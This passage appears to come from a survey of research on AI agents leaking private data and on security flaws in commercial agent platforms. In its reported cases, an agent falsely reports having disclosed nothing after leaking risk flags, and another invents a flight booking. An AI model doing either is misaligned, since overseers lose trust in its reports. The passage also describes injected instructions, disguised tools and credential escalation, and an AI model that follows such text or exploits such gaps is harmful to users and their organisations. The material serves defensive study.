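Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, added agents that weren't authorised to see the protected data to 485 AgentLeak scenarios, and recorded which agent received each secret. Without any attack, the secret reached an added agent in 35.3% of scenarios with one coordinator and six workers, and in 49.9% with a two-level hierarchy of seven agents. The share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across all arrangements and attack levels, so the extra agents spread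 much the same secrets to more recipients. The added agents lacked permission because the original scenarios had no rules for them. The experiment therefore shows how far data travels by default, not how often a business would break a policy it had written for those agents.

### Results for newer models and other frameworks

AgentLeak calls the problem systemic because it found similar leak rates across four frameworks. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested eight frameworks with the same model and scenarios, and their rates varied much more, from 0.29% in Google's Agent Development Kit to 43.38% in AutoGen, after excluding authorised disclosures. Four frameworks were above 20% and the other four below 1%. The two studies count leaks differently, so their rates are not directly comparable, but the large spread within the second study shows that the choice of framework matters.

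How a framework passes information may explain some of the variation. AutoGen's agents send one another messages, and an agent can drop details each time it rewrites one. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read. In the seven-agent hierarchy, when a secret had to pass through an intermediary to reach any added agent, it did so in 2.8% of AutoGen runs and 60.3% of LangGraph runs. Ogundoyin and Ikram caution that scheduling and other differences could contribute.

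Newer models sometimes leaked more than older ones. Across the larger arrangements, secrets reached added agents in 57.1% to 65.8% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini, compared with 21.4% to 23.5% with the older Llama 3.3 70B and 9.3% to 11.5% with Gemini-3.7-Flash. Gemini rarely forwarded identifiers such as account numbers, but it forwarded criminal history in 63.6% of cases, which an auditor who plants only fake card numbers would miss.

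Most of these leaks were direct. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for cases in which an agent could reconstruct a secret from fragments that did not disclose it, and confirmed none in 179,098 checks. In scripted conversations, 25.9% of requests to confirm a value led to a disclosure, compared with at most 2.7% for any other kind of turn.

Other experiments without attackers also found substantial leaks. *MAGPIE* has 200 collaborative tasks that agents cannot solve without using private information, so withholding everything fails. GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a month on a social network of thousands of agents. An agent was eight times more likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing another agent do so, and leak rates stayed above 37.8% even with explicit privacy instructions.

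### What the defences cost

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested defences on a smaller set of attack-free scenarios they designed to provoke disclosure. With no defence, the leak rate was 48% for final answers and 31% for internal channels. A filter on the final answer reduced leaks in answers to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%, because it did not check the messages. Telling the agents to protect privacy reduced leaks in answers to 19%, but internal leaks only to 29%. LlamaGuard and PromptGuard, two safety classifiers from Meta, also worked well on answers but barely reduced internal leaks.

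Filtering the messages themselves worked better. In 120 scenarios, a prototype that masked every field outside the allowed set cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion fell modestly, from 78.6% to 73.9%, but the prototype had a ready-made allowed set for each scenario, which a business would have to write for itself. When the researchers banned all sharing of sensitive data between agents in another 50 scenarios, completion fell to between 35% and 65%.

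A filter can preserve more useful information by considering the recipient. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter masks a value only when the receiving agent has no right to it. It reduced leakage from 96.7% to 29.25%, about as much as masking everything did, but let through 94.1% of authorised disclosures, compared with 20.5% when everything was masked. Nearly all the remaining leaks were values that the detector had failed to recognise, so better permission rules alone would not have stopped them.

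*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), an Oracle paper on a guard for agent systems, reran AgentLeak with more recent models. It monitored four of AgentLeak's seven channels, covering answers, messages between agents and tool calls. The guard combines checks inside each agent with checks on the traffic between agents.

| Model | Attacks that caused a leak, no guard | With MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|
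| GPT-5.6-Terra | 23.1% | 5.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 24.9% | 3.8% |
| Grok-4.3 | 42.8% | 17.0% |

The unguarded rates are well below AgentLeak's, which may reflect better models. However, the channels differ, and the agents completed few tasks even without an attack. Muse-Glimmer-30B finished 18.0% of the attack-free tasks without the guard and 17.1% with it. An agent that stops early has fewer chances to leak, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks.

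Kachuee and colleagues also tested parts of the guard separately on GPT-5.6-Terra. Fixed rules about which agents may communicate, in what formats and with what capabilities barely helped, reducing leaks from 23.1% to 22.8%. A message can follow an approved route in an approved format and still contain the wrong data. Using a language model to check the content of messages reduced leaks to 5.7%. Fixed controls can also prevent leaks if they restrict the data itself. FIDES, a design that keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the work, allowed no leaks in these tests with any of the three models. But across all six benchmarks in the study, it completed too few ordinary tasks to meet the researchers' standard.

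### Leaks in a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Users often don't see this text, but a platform may store it in its traces. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented personal profiles and asked whether to share particular details in situations such as a restaurant booking. They told the models to replace personal data in the reasoning with placeholders. Eight reasoning models still wrote out at least one real detail in 19% to 78% of cases, and seven of them used placeholders in at most about 1% of cases.

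Models also continued reasoning in their answers, in 5.55% of outputs on average. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give a user's age for a restaurant booking, then resumed reasoning in the visible answer and stated that the user was 41. Making three of the models reason for longer reduced the private data in their answers but increased it in their reasoning. Masking the data before the model answered made answers only 3.13 percentage points more private on average and reduced the models' usefulness by 8.13 points.

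Green and colleagues used only models with published weights, partly because many commercial providers hide the raw reasoning. The follow-up *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (November 2026) found that the problem persists in newer open models. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Instructing the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them. Switching reasoning on reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked data from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies exposed data when the reasoning was included. If the kitchenware shop stores its agent's reasoning, it needs to restrict access to that text as carefully as access to the customer database.

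### One customer's data in another customer's conversation

AgentLeak's memory figure comes from separate scenarios, so it cannot measure whether a note about Mara would turn up in the next customer's conversation. Reid and colleagues call that failure *context leakage*, in which data a system handles for one principal surfaces in its work for another. They give two causes. Developers train most models to talk with one user at a time, so a model has no reliable way to track which person may see what. Agents also pass work on in free text, and the next agent can't tell which details the sender should have removed. They cite leak rates of roughly 40% when models summarised meetings between several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions.

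*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a service agent that looks up one user's balance and later mentions it to another user. The agent can state the balance in the first conversation, but repeating it in the second is a violation. The paper points out that benchmarks that clear the memory between tasks can't detect this leak.

Newer tests include several users but leave part of this gap open. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives each user a private context and makes the agent decide what to write into a shared one. *PiSAs* (2026) measures accidental leaks between cooperating users of one system, but it evaluates each task separately, so it does not cover information that resurfaces in a later task.

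Reid and colleagues recommend a separate context for each principal and task where the design permits it. Alternatively, the agents could handle only placeholders, such as "customer address", while a trusted program checks permissions and fills in the real values at the end. To test either control, the shop would have to keep the memory from one test customer to the next, as it does with real customers. It would then search the answers, messages and tool calls produced for the second customer for the first customer's details.

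## Experiments on ordinary tasks and on auditing agents as they run

AgentLeak and its successors mostly measured what agents pass to one another inside one system. An agent working alone can also leak data, even without an attacker. For example, when a user asks for a reply to a colleague, the agent may read the mailbox and calendar to write it and include something private from the mailbox.

### How often a single agent overshares

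*AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) measured this kind of leak with working software. It turned 389 scenarios from PrivacyLens, an earlier collection of privacy test cases, into tasks that an agent can carry out. The agent works with six self-hosted open-source services, including a mail server, two chat programs, a wiki and a calendar, and has to find invented records in them through MCP tools. Each PrivacyLens scenario came with a pre-written trace of about two reading steps. Agents working live averaged five, partly because searches came back empty and they had to try again.

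Each task has a list of protected facts, typically two. A task counts as a leak if at least two of three judge models classify the agent's final message or post as disclosing at least one of them. With no safeguard, GPT-5.4 leaked in 33.4% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 58.8%. The five models averaged 46.8%, and a general instruction to protect privacy lowered that average only to 43.0%.

More recent models still leak. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in settings such as email, shared documents and WhatsApp. In single runs, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's Agent Development Kit. Running each task five times raised the share with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points, so one run without a leak is weak evidence that a task is safe.

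Those rates come from a stress test, and everyday requests might produce lower ones. A model had rewritten the instructions to tempt agents into oversharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing. The differences between types of data are more informative. Agents leaked credit-card information 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7%. In one case, a recruiter asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to update a hiring manager on a candidate, and the agent included a background-check record that the manager did not need.

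Oversharing often begins when an agent reads more than it needs. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents read, whether or not they later disclosed it. In each of its 1,182 cases, the agent could complete the task without reading extra data. For example, an agent that needed two laboratory results could request only those two fields or the patient's whole record. Ten models read data outside the task's scope in 6.8% to 52.0% of cases. Models that completed more tasks also tended to read more than they needed, so a low rate may partly reflect a weak model. Privacy instructions reduced the excess only slightly. The kitchenware shop would therefore do better to limit what its database tool returns than to instruct its agent to protect privacy.

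### Twelve workplace and personal tasks

In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published a joint test of more ordinary requests, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). The 12 tasks included onboarding new staff, scheduling a meeting, handling a refund and booking a flight. Each institute contributed six tasks, then ran all 12 in its own separately built test system, ten times on each of three models. The models are unnamed, but two are closed and one has published weights. A fourth model played the user and graded the runs, using yes/no questions such as whether an email disclosed an API key.

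A run passed only if the agent did the whole task correctly and met every condition for handling data safely. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs passed, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. The failures include ordinary mistakes as well as leaks. On data handling alone, two models were fully safe in 36.5% to 56.7% of runs. The best model, labelled Model B in the report, was fully safe in at least 98% of runs on Singapore's tasks, but in only 53% to 60% on Korea's, many of which involved publishing material based on internal records.

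An agent could do its job correctly and still leak every time. In Singapore's runs of a task about a late delivery, two models met every correctness condition but broke at least one safety condition in every run. The task did put some pressure on the agents, because the simulated customer kept asking for the supplier's details and prices.

Baek and colleagues sort the failures into five categories. The examples below for data awareness, audience awareness and policy compliance are failures they recorded. The examples for the other two categories illustrate the definitions.

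| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data awareness | The agent mishandles information that is sensitive wherever it goes | A support agent includes a customer's access tokens in an internal email |
| Audience awareness | The agent sends information to the wrong people or place | An agent writing public help articles exposes customer information from support tickets |
| Policy compliance | The agent breaks a written rule for the task | A refund agent tells a customer about an internal risk flag |
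| Data minimisation | The agent takes or passes on more than the task needs | An agent puts a traveller's personal details in a shared calendar entry |
| Access-boundary awareness | The agent uses tools or records outside the task | An agent opens records that have nothing to do with the request |

In the refund case, the agent correctly noted in its reasoning that it must not share risk flags with the customer. It then sent the customer a message listing them, and afterwards reported that it had revealed nothing. The leak was visible only in the text of the message, so an auditor who relied on the reasoning or the closing report would have passed this run.

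### What agents disclosed in a live trial

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week trial in February 2026 in which 20 researchers interacted with agents that had their own email accounts. One agent gave a researcher who was not its owner the senders and subject lines of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and then the text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number in an email, but sent the whole message when asked for the full email. It contained the number, a bank account number and medical details, all invented for the test. A third agent gave out its owner's private email address.

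In the two mailbox cases, nothing checked whether the person asking had a right to read the owner's mail. The researchers were trying to make the agents fail, and they did not estimate a failure rate. They also went against the security advice for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that is not meant for several users at once.

A later code audit in *SudoBench* (2026) helps explain the disclosures. It covers OpenClaw and three related programs, and none of the four gives the model a stable identifier for the person writing or a list of what that person may do. OpenClaw checks whether the sender is the owner, but uses the result only to block certain tools. The project describes this as a design choice for an assistant with one trusted operator. The agent's security depends on that assumption, which no longer holds when a team shares the agent.

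### How AgentPrivArena's auditor checks outgoing messages

Reading a trace after the run can reveal a leak but cannot stop it. Wang and Zhang therefore built AgentPrivAudit, which uses a second model to check the agent's work during the run. In their main tests, that model was GPT-5.4.

After the agent reads each batch of records, the auditor first uses an *extractor* to turn their contents into a list of possible information flows. Each entry has the five parts of a norm in contextual integrity, including the sender and the condition for sharing. The extractor may give the agent brief advice, but it does not hide or alter the records.

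When the agent tries to send a message or publish a post, the platform holds the call while an *arbiter* compares the draft with the list. The arbiter can allow a piece of information, block it, or require more general wording. If the arbiter rejects the draft, the agent writes another.

In one task, a colleague asked about a patient's appointment in a public team channel. The auditor cleared the appointment time for sharing, called for a vaguer description of the purpose, and blocked the patient's diabetes diagnosis. The agent's first draft mentioned a follow-up for ongoing care, and the arbiter rejected it because others in the channel would see it. The next draft gave only the day, and the arbiter rejected that too. The agent finally said it could not share appointment details in the channel. This reply protected the patient but did not answer the colleague's question, and all three judges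 gave it zero for helpfulness.

Such failures did not lower the average much. The table shows the results for all five models, with helpfulness scored from 0 to 3.

| Safeguard | Tasks with a leak | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 2.60 |
| General privacy instruction | 43.0% | 2.64 |
| Auditor asks whether a fact identifies someone other than the user | 26.5% | 2.55 |
| Auditor asks whether the task needs the fact | 19.7% | 2.59 |
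| Auditor asks whether sharing the fact is appropriate in context | 17.8% | 2.59 |

The contextual question can catch disclosures that a search for personal identifiers would miss. When an agent replied to the user's father in a shared channel, the arbiter objected to the word "Dad" because it revealed to everyone else in the channel that the two were related. Some users would find that excessive. Asking simply whether the task needs a fact did almost as well overall, and an operator may find this easier to apply because it doesn't require agreement on what is appropriate.

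Enforcing a rule reduced leaks far more than stating it. The leak rate averaged 40.7% across four models when Wang and Zhang wrote the same three questions into the agents' instructions, and 21.7% when the auditor enforced them. The choice of auditor also mattered more than the choice of agent. Replacing GPT-5.4 as auditor with a version of Grok that does not reason before answering raised leaks by 6 to 10 points, while exchanging the same two models as agents made no significant difference. Auditing took more computation, because an audited task used about twice as many tokens, the units of text a model processes.

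### Which facts the auditor misses

The arbiter can rule only on flows that the extractor has listed. In the best configuration, agents read 74.2% of the protected facts, and the extractor listed 70.5% of the facts they read. It never represented the other 29.5% as flows. The share of all protected facts on the list was therefore

0.742 × 0.705 ≈ 0.523

which leaves 47.7% outside the auditor's inventory. That figure makes the blind spot look larger than it is, because it includes the 25.8% of facts that the agents never read and so could hardly disclose. The facts that an agent had read and the auditor had missed come to 0.742 × 0.295, or about 21.9% of the total.

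Wang and Zhang attribute most of the remaining leaks to these missing entries, and recommend improving the extractor before the arbiter. The extractor missed a similar share of facts under all three questions, between 26.9% and 29.5%, which suggests that a better rule would not fix the omissions. However, because these percentages measure missed facts, they do not show how many of the remaining leaks came from missing entries rather than wrong rulings.

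The design also lets messages through when the auditor fails, so Wang and Zhang warn against relying on it to stop an attacker who can cause such a failure.

### Comparing behaviour with a privacy policy

An operator has to choose the rule that AgentPrivAudit enforces. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) instead derives its rule from the model provider's published privacy policy. Four language models each translate the policy into entries that specify a type of data, how the company collects it, what the company uses it for, who may receive it and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent includes a type of data in the rule only if at least three of the models found it in the policy. While the agent runs, a program on the user's computer labels the personal data passing between the agent, the model and the tools. AudAgent follows each labelled item from collection through use to disclosure,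 and can flag or block a step that the policy does not allow.

The labels are the least reliable part. The program found 75% of the personal data in one set of 100 examples but only 52% in another. The translation also loses detail because it reduces every purpose to "relevant" or "irrelevant".

Zheng and colleagues used US Social Security numbers as a test case because none of the four providers' policies explicitly protected them. They asked agents running Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek to look up the user's number with a web search tool, and all four refused. They then asked the agents to save the number to a file. The tool for this looked like a file-saving tool but was a web search, which would pass the number to a third party. The Claude and Gemini agents used it. The DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and the GPT-4o agent refused.

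RIT's announcement, *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents*, reports that three of the agents failed to refuse but doesn't mention that the tool was disguised. This omission changes the meaning of the result, because saving a user's own number to a file at the user's request is reasonable, and GPT-4o's refusal would annoy many users. The experiment is better evidence of a gap at the tool boundary, where nobody had checked that the tool did what its description said. AudAgent has a built-in rule against disclosing Social Security numbers to any tool, which works however the tool is described, provided that the program recognises the number.

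### Repairing the code before deployment

An operator can also remove some leaks before an agent runs. In July 2026, Shukla, Bellov and colleagues automated this in *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening*. Their system scans an application's source code for paths by which sensitive data could leave. It then changes the code on the riskiest paths, for example by restricting where a tool can send data or by replacing a free-text field with a fixed format. Finally, it tests the repaired application with attacks and ordinary tasks and uses any failures to guide another round of repairs, up to ten rounds in all.

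They tested five applications, three of which they had written. One was a human resources assistant that could reveal an employee's leave balance and bonus records to a colleague, because it did not properly check who was asking before it fetched them. The most effective attacks, which used urgency or high stakes to press the agent into breaking its rules, succeeded in 26.7% to 58.4% of attempts before the repairs. Afterwards, no attack succeeded against four of the applications, but 7.4% of the pressure attacks still succeeded against the fifth, a network-monitoring assistant.

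The 91% reduction that the paper reports for that assistant is based on the sum of the success rates of four types of attack. For pressure attacks alone, the reduction was 87%. Without the scan, the system made the same changes everywhere, and 17.6% to 36.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the application.

The repairs reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the human resources assistant completed from 100% to 76.9%. Shukla and colleagues add that applications with several users need stronger authorization than their system enforces. They measured leaks only under attack, so their results do not show whether a repaired agent would keep a diagnosis out of an ordinary email.

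### What the experimenters decide

Every leak rate in these experiments depends on a list of what the agent should have kept private. Wang and Zhang took their list from PrivacyLens. Zhang and colleagues defined the least data each task needed themselves. Guo and colleagues had a model play three people with different attitudes to privacy, and listed an item as private only if all three agreed that disclosing it would be wrong. This makes the test clear-cut but excludes borderline cases, which may be the ones a business argues about most.

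The average of 46.8% is therefore not the rate at which agents leak in real offices. The fall to 17.8% is a more reliable measure of the auditor's effect, because the tasks, the protected facts and the judges were the same in both conditions. Even identical tasks can give different results in another test system. For example, on Singapore's tasks, Model B passed 58.3% of its runs in Singapore's system and 35.0% in Korea's.

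Models also do most of the grading. No human had checked the judges' verdicts in *AgentPrivArena* when Wang and Zhang published it, and the three judges agreed least on the runs with the best-performing auditor. Baek and colleagues checked a tenth of their runs by hand, and people agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's.

A judge can mistake inaction for safety, as one disagreement with a human reviewer shows. An agent had to summarise a set of software issues while leaving out the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The judge counted this as careful handling, but the reviewer said that the agent's handling of secrets had never been tested.

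Some agents also noticed that the test was artificial. When a flight-booking site failed to open, one agent reasoned that it was in a demonstration and made up a reservation.

The choice of tasks leaves out other leaks. Wang and Zhang's software could not recreate group conversations in direct messages, so they dropped scenarios in which the harm depends on a wide internal audience. They also reset the services after each task, so nothing an agent learned in one task could surface in the next. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of agent privacy, identifies the two least covered risks as disclosures that add up over a session and the sensitive conclusions that someone can draw from them. A test that checks each message against a list of protected facts can miss both, because no single message has to contain anything on the list.

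## Tests of who can call commercial platforms and what their agents may do

Security companies usually test finished products, whereas the researchers in the experiments described so far built their own test systems and counted what went wrong. The companies look for missing checks, report them to the product's maker, and publish the results. Their tests have found gaps at the entry boundary, which governs who can call an agent, and at the identity boundary, which governs what the agent's credentials allow.

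Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against the flaws they find. They choose which products to test and seldom publish failed attacks, so the number of published flaws doesn't show which platforms are weakest. Several reports describe flaws in Google's platforms, which may mean that these are weaker than others or only that more people have examined them. The individual findings are more reliable, because in most cases the vendor confirmed the behaviour by patching, documenting or defending it.

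### Vertex AI's default service account

Vertex AI is Google's cloud service for building and running AI models and agents. An agent that a customer deploys there needs an identity to use other Google services, and by default Google attaches a service account that it manages. This account should reach only what the agent's job requires. *Double Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that the account could reach much more.

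The researchers deployed their own agent, which exposed the account's credentials and let them read every storage bucket, or file container, in the customer's project. Suppose the kitchenware shop ran its support agent on Vertex AI and kept its payroll files in the same project. The agent's account could then read the payroll by default, although nobody at the shop had reviewed or approved that permission.

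The credentials also gave the researchers access to some of Google's repositories that ordinary user accounts could not open. The researchers downloaded the software images at the core of Vertex AI's agent service and saw the names of other images they had not known about.

Unit 42 also found limits to what the credentials could reach. They could not open another internal Google bucket named in the deployment's files. The account's tokens were in principle broad enough to cover Gmail, Calendar and Drive in Google Workspace, but reading them required a separate permission that Google does not grant by default. Google also confirmed that the account cannot alter the production images, so an attacker could not use it to plant code in other customers' agents. The researchers had to deploy a malicious agent themselves, so they showed how much a compromised agent could read, not how an outsider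 would compromise one.

Two months earlier, in *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of XM Cyber, another security company, had examined who inside an organisation could take over such an account. They found that anyone with permission to update an agent could gain the rights of its service account, including the same four permissions to list and read storage that Unit 42 later reported. Those rights also covered all the agents' chat sessions and stored memories, so a person who could update the shop's agent could read what every customer had told it.

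Their other finding concerned Ray on Vertex AI, a feature for spreading computing work over many machines. A person with the read-only "Viewer" role could gain full control of a cluster's main machine. The machine's service account could read and write data in storage and in Google's BigQuery database, but it could not manage identities or permissions.

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", but passed their report to the product team to decide whether a fix was necessary. The reply makes some sense for the agent service, where permission to update an agent includes, by design, permission to run code in it. It makes less sense for Ray, because an administrator who gives a colleague the Viewer role has no reason to expect that the colleague can change data.

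After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses accounts and resources. It also recommended that customers replace the default account with their own, which should have only the permissions the agent needs. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* also describes the remedy as a change to the documentation. Google has since changed how developers deploy agents, and Unit 42 warns that its original test code may no longer work. But neither report mentions that Google reduced the default account's permissions, so customers still have to find out which account their agents use and what it can read.

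### One secret for every ServiceNow customer

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run IT support and other internal services. Employees can message its chatbot from programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. Before acting on a message, the platform therefore needs proof that an approved outside program sent it and proof of which employee wrote it. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that some connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents required no real proof of either.

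An outside program had to present a secret to prove that it was approved, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. Anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any organisation where these connections were active. The program then had only to supply an employee's email address, and ServiceNow treated the conversation as that employee's without asking for a password or a second login factor.

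Costello judged that these two faults alone carried relatively little risk. At worst, a stranger could message human support staff in an employee's name, but could not see the reply. The danger came from an example AI agent that ServiceNow included with its product, which could create records in any table of the database. By running this agent in an administrator's name, Costello created a new account with full administrator rights. This worked as long as the agent was switched on, even if the customer had not connected it to a chat channel.

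The agent asked for human approval before it created each record, but this made no difference because the platform accepted the approval from the same unidentified caller. An approval step protects an organisation only if the platform identifies the person approving.

The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and classifies it as "execution with unnecessary privileges". That label describes the example agent better than it describes the platform's acceptance of an email address as proof of identity. Both were audit gaps. The stranger got in because the platform didn't verify identity, which would have been only a nuisance if an unreviewed default permission hadn't then allowed control of the whole system.

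ServiceNow fixed the flaw a week after AppOmni reported it by replacing the shared credentials and removing the example agent. CyberScoop reported that most of the installations ServiceNow hosts received the fix on October 30, 2025, while customers who run the software themselves got updates to install. ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before then, and in January 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation either. On November 8, 2026, a statistical forecast attached to the flaw's record put the chance of exploitation within the next 30 days at 53%. The forecast is based on the flaw's features and doesn't show that an attack has occurred, but it matters to any customer who never installed the update.

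AppOmni warns that the same weakness may remain in connections that customers built themselves. ServiceNow lets a customer require a second login factor for any connection, but the setting works only if a separate script, which links outside users to their accounts, carries out the check. An auditor who read only the settings page could approve a connection that still accepts an email address as proof of identity.

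### Permissions that reached beyond one agent

Google's Dialogflow CX is a platform for customer-service chatbots much like the kitchenware shop's. A company can give someone permission to edit a single chatbot, which should not let them affect any others. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes how this limit failed. Developers can add their own code to a chatbot, and Google ran the code of all such chatbots in a customer's project in one shared environment. There, one chatbot's code could change the system files that the others relied on.

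In its own test project, Varonis found that permission to edit one chatbot also let it read conversations in every other chatbot that contained code, and write replies in those conversations. If the shop had let a contractor edit its opening-hours chatbot, the contractor could have read Mara's complaint and asked for her card number while posing as the support agent.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. A Google spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) said that the company knew of no compromised customers and that customers did not need to do anything. Customers have little way to check the first claim, because they could not see into the shared environment and their logs did not record the change to the system files. According to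 Varonis, both companies recommend that customers review past edits to their chatbots, since the record of those edits includes at least the first step of such an attack.

Dialogflow CX already had flaws at both boundaries. *CVE-2025-13427* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw that let people without a login talk to restricted chatbots and draw on their knowledge. Google updated the product in August 2025. *CVE-2025-12952*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes another that let a developer who could edit one agent's links to outside services gain rights over resources across the project. So the rule that an editor's power ends at one agent failed in two separate parts of the product. A customer would learn more by testing that rule with a low-privileged account than by checking that Google had closed each known flaw.

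Amazon had a similar problem with credentials in Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. A customer can give an agent or tool a *role*, which supplies temporary credentials with chosen permissions. Only the agent's own work should use these credentials. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust found a way to bypass this restriction through a helper function that installs software packages. The function did not properly check that a package name was only a name, so text from an untrusted source could run as a command in the sandbox where the agent executes code.

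Amazon released a fix in April 2026, Garcia got past it, and Amazon released another in July that treated the name strictly as text. The sandbox confined the commands, as intended. The flaw exposed credentials only where a customer had attached a role to the sandbox, so a customer whose agent used it only for arithmetic could have avoided the exposure by not attaching one.

In its security bulletin on the original flaw, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, advised customers who could not upgrade against passing text from users or other outside sources to the function. The later AWS (2026) bulletin extended the warning to text that a model generates. The extension is sensible because anyone who can influence what a model reads may be able to influence what it writes.

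Amazon has not treated the other gap that BeyondTrust found as a bug. According to BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, one permission lets its holder run commands on the virtual machine that hosts an agent, without going through the agent or its model. The holder can then read the credentials of the agent's role. A developer without access to the customer database could use those credentials to gain the rights of an agent that has access. Instructions to the model and filters on its output don't prevent this, because the commands bypass the model. The gap affects agents that use Amazon's own permission system to decide who may call them, but not those that require a signed web token.

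Amazon includes this permission in its ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore, so an administrator can grant it without seeing its name. AWS recommends withholding it from anyone who does not need to run commands directly. Amazon's main audit log leaves out calls that use this permission unless the customer turns on extra logging, and even then it records who made a call but not the command. A separate log keeps the commands sent to agents. Customers have to set up their own log for the code sandbox, and BeyondTrust found no AWS log that shows what happens inside a browser session.

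Agentverse, an agent platform from Fetch.ai, lacks a boundary that the other platforms' developers at least tried to draw. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, audited it in the first quarter of 2026, working from 204 documented functions and testing each category on the live service. They found that stored secrets, such as keys for outside services, belong to a customer's account and that all the account's agents share them. On such a platform, the shop's helper agent, which only needs to open tracking pages, would have access to the payment company's key.

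Agentverse had no permission system for deciding which agent may use what, and its only record of agents' actions was a log that discards old entries. Dey and Viradecha rate the absence of separate secrets for each agent as a high-severity gap. They were planning the platform's development, so they had less reason than a security vendor to stress the danger. But they report no attempt to make one agent take another's key and no response from Fetch.ai, and they warn that the platform was changing quickly. Their finding is best read as a description of its design in early 2026.

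### Instructions that did not come from the user

A platform can correctly identify the signed-in user and still treat someone else's instructions as theirs. ChatGPT users create OpenAI's Workspace Agents by describing what they want in a conversation with a builder. The agents can use services such as Gmail, Slack and Google Drive, and can run on a schedule. Only the signed-in user should be able to tell the builder what to create. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, found that the builder also obeyed instructions in a link as soon as the user opened it.

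The builder did not ask the user to confirm the instruction. It also let the instruction change the settings that decide which actions need the user's approval. An outsider could therefore have created an agent with access to the user's mail and files and the approval step already off. The builder's preview offered no protection, because it ran the new agent on the user's real accounts.

The attack needed a victim who was logged in, had access to Workspace Agents, had already connected at least one service, and clicked the link. These conditions are ordinary in an office that uses the product. Zenity Labs reported the flaw on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. According to *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026), OpenAI removed the feature of the link that carried the instruction and had detected no abuse.

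Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, had a related gap that took longer to close. The assistant can carry out tasks in a browser where the user is already logged in to other services. A task should start only when the user clicks on it, but Manifold Security found that the assistant did not check whether a click came from a person or a program. According to the security news site The Hacker News (2026), another browser extension with access to claude.ai could simulate a click and start any of nine built-in tasks. Three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

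The flaw's severity depends on the user's settings. By default, Claude asks for approval before it acts, so the user would see an unexpected request and could refuse it. A user who has turned on "Act without asking" would see no request. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other. The attacking extension must also be able to run code on claude.ai. Some coverage blurred these conditions, including *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), which said that any extension a user installs can quietly hijack the assistant.

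The nine fixed tasks were a partial remedy for an earlier flaw, which another security company, LayerX, had named ClaudeBleed. Until May 2026, an extension could give Claude any instruction. Anthropic then restricted outside callers to the fixed list, which limited what an attacker could request but still did not verify who was making the request.

Manifold reported the simulated clicks on May 21, along with a second weakness: the web address that opens Claude's side panel can switch off the approval step. Anthropic closed both reports. It said the click problem belonged to the ClaudeBleed report, which was still open pending a complete fix, but by early June it had marked its internal report as resolved. The Hacker News unpacked the version current on July 14 and found both weaknesses still there. This evidence is stronger than in most of the cases because The Hacker News has no security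 product to sell and examined the code itself. It found no public response from Anthropic to Manifold's findings. Outsiders could not tell whether "resolved" meant a fix was on its way or Anthropic had accepted the remaining risk.

### Who is responsible for a default

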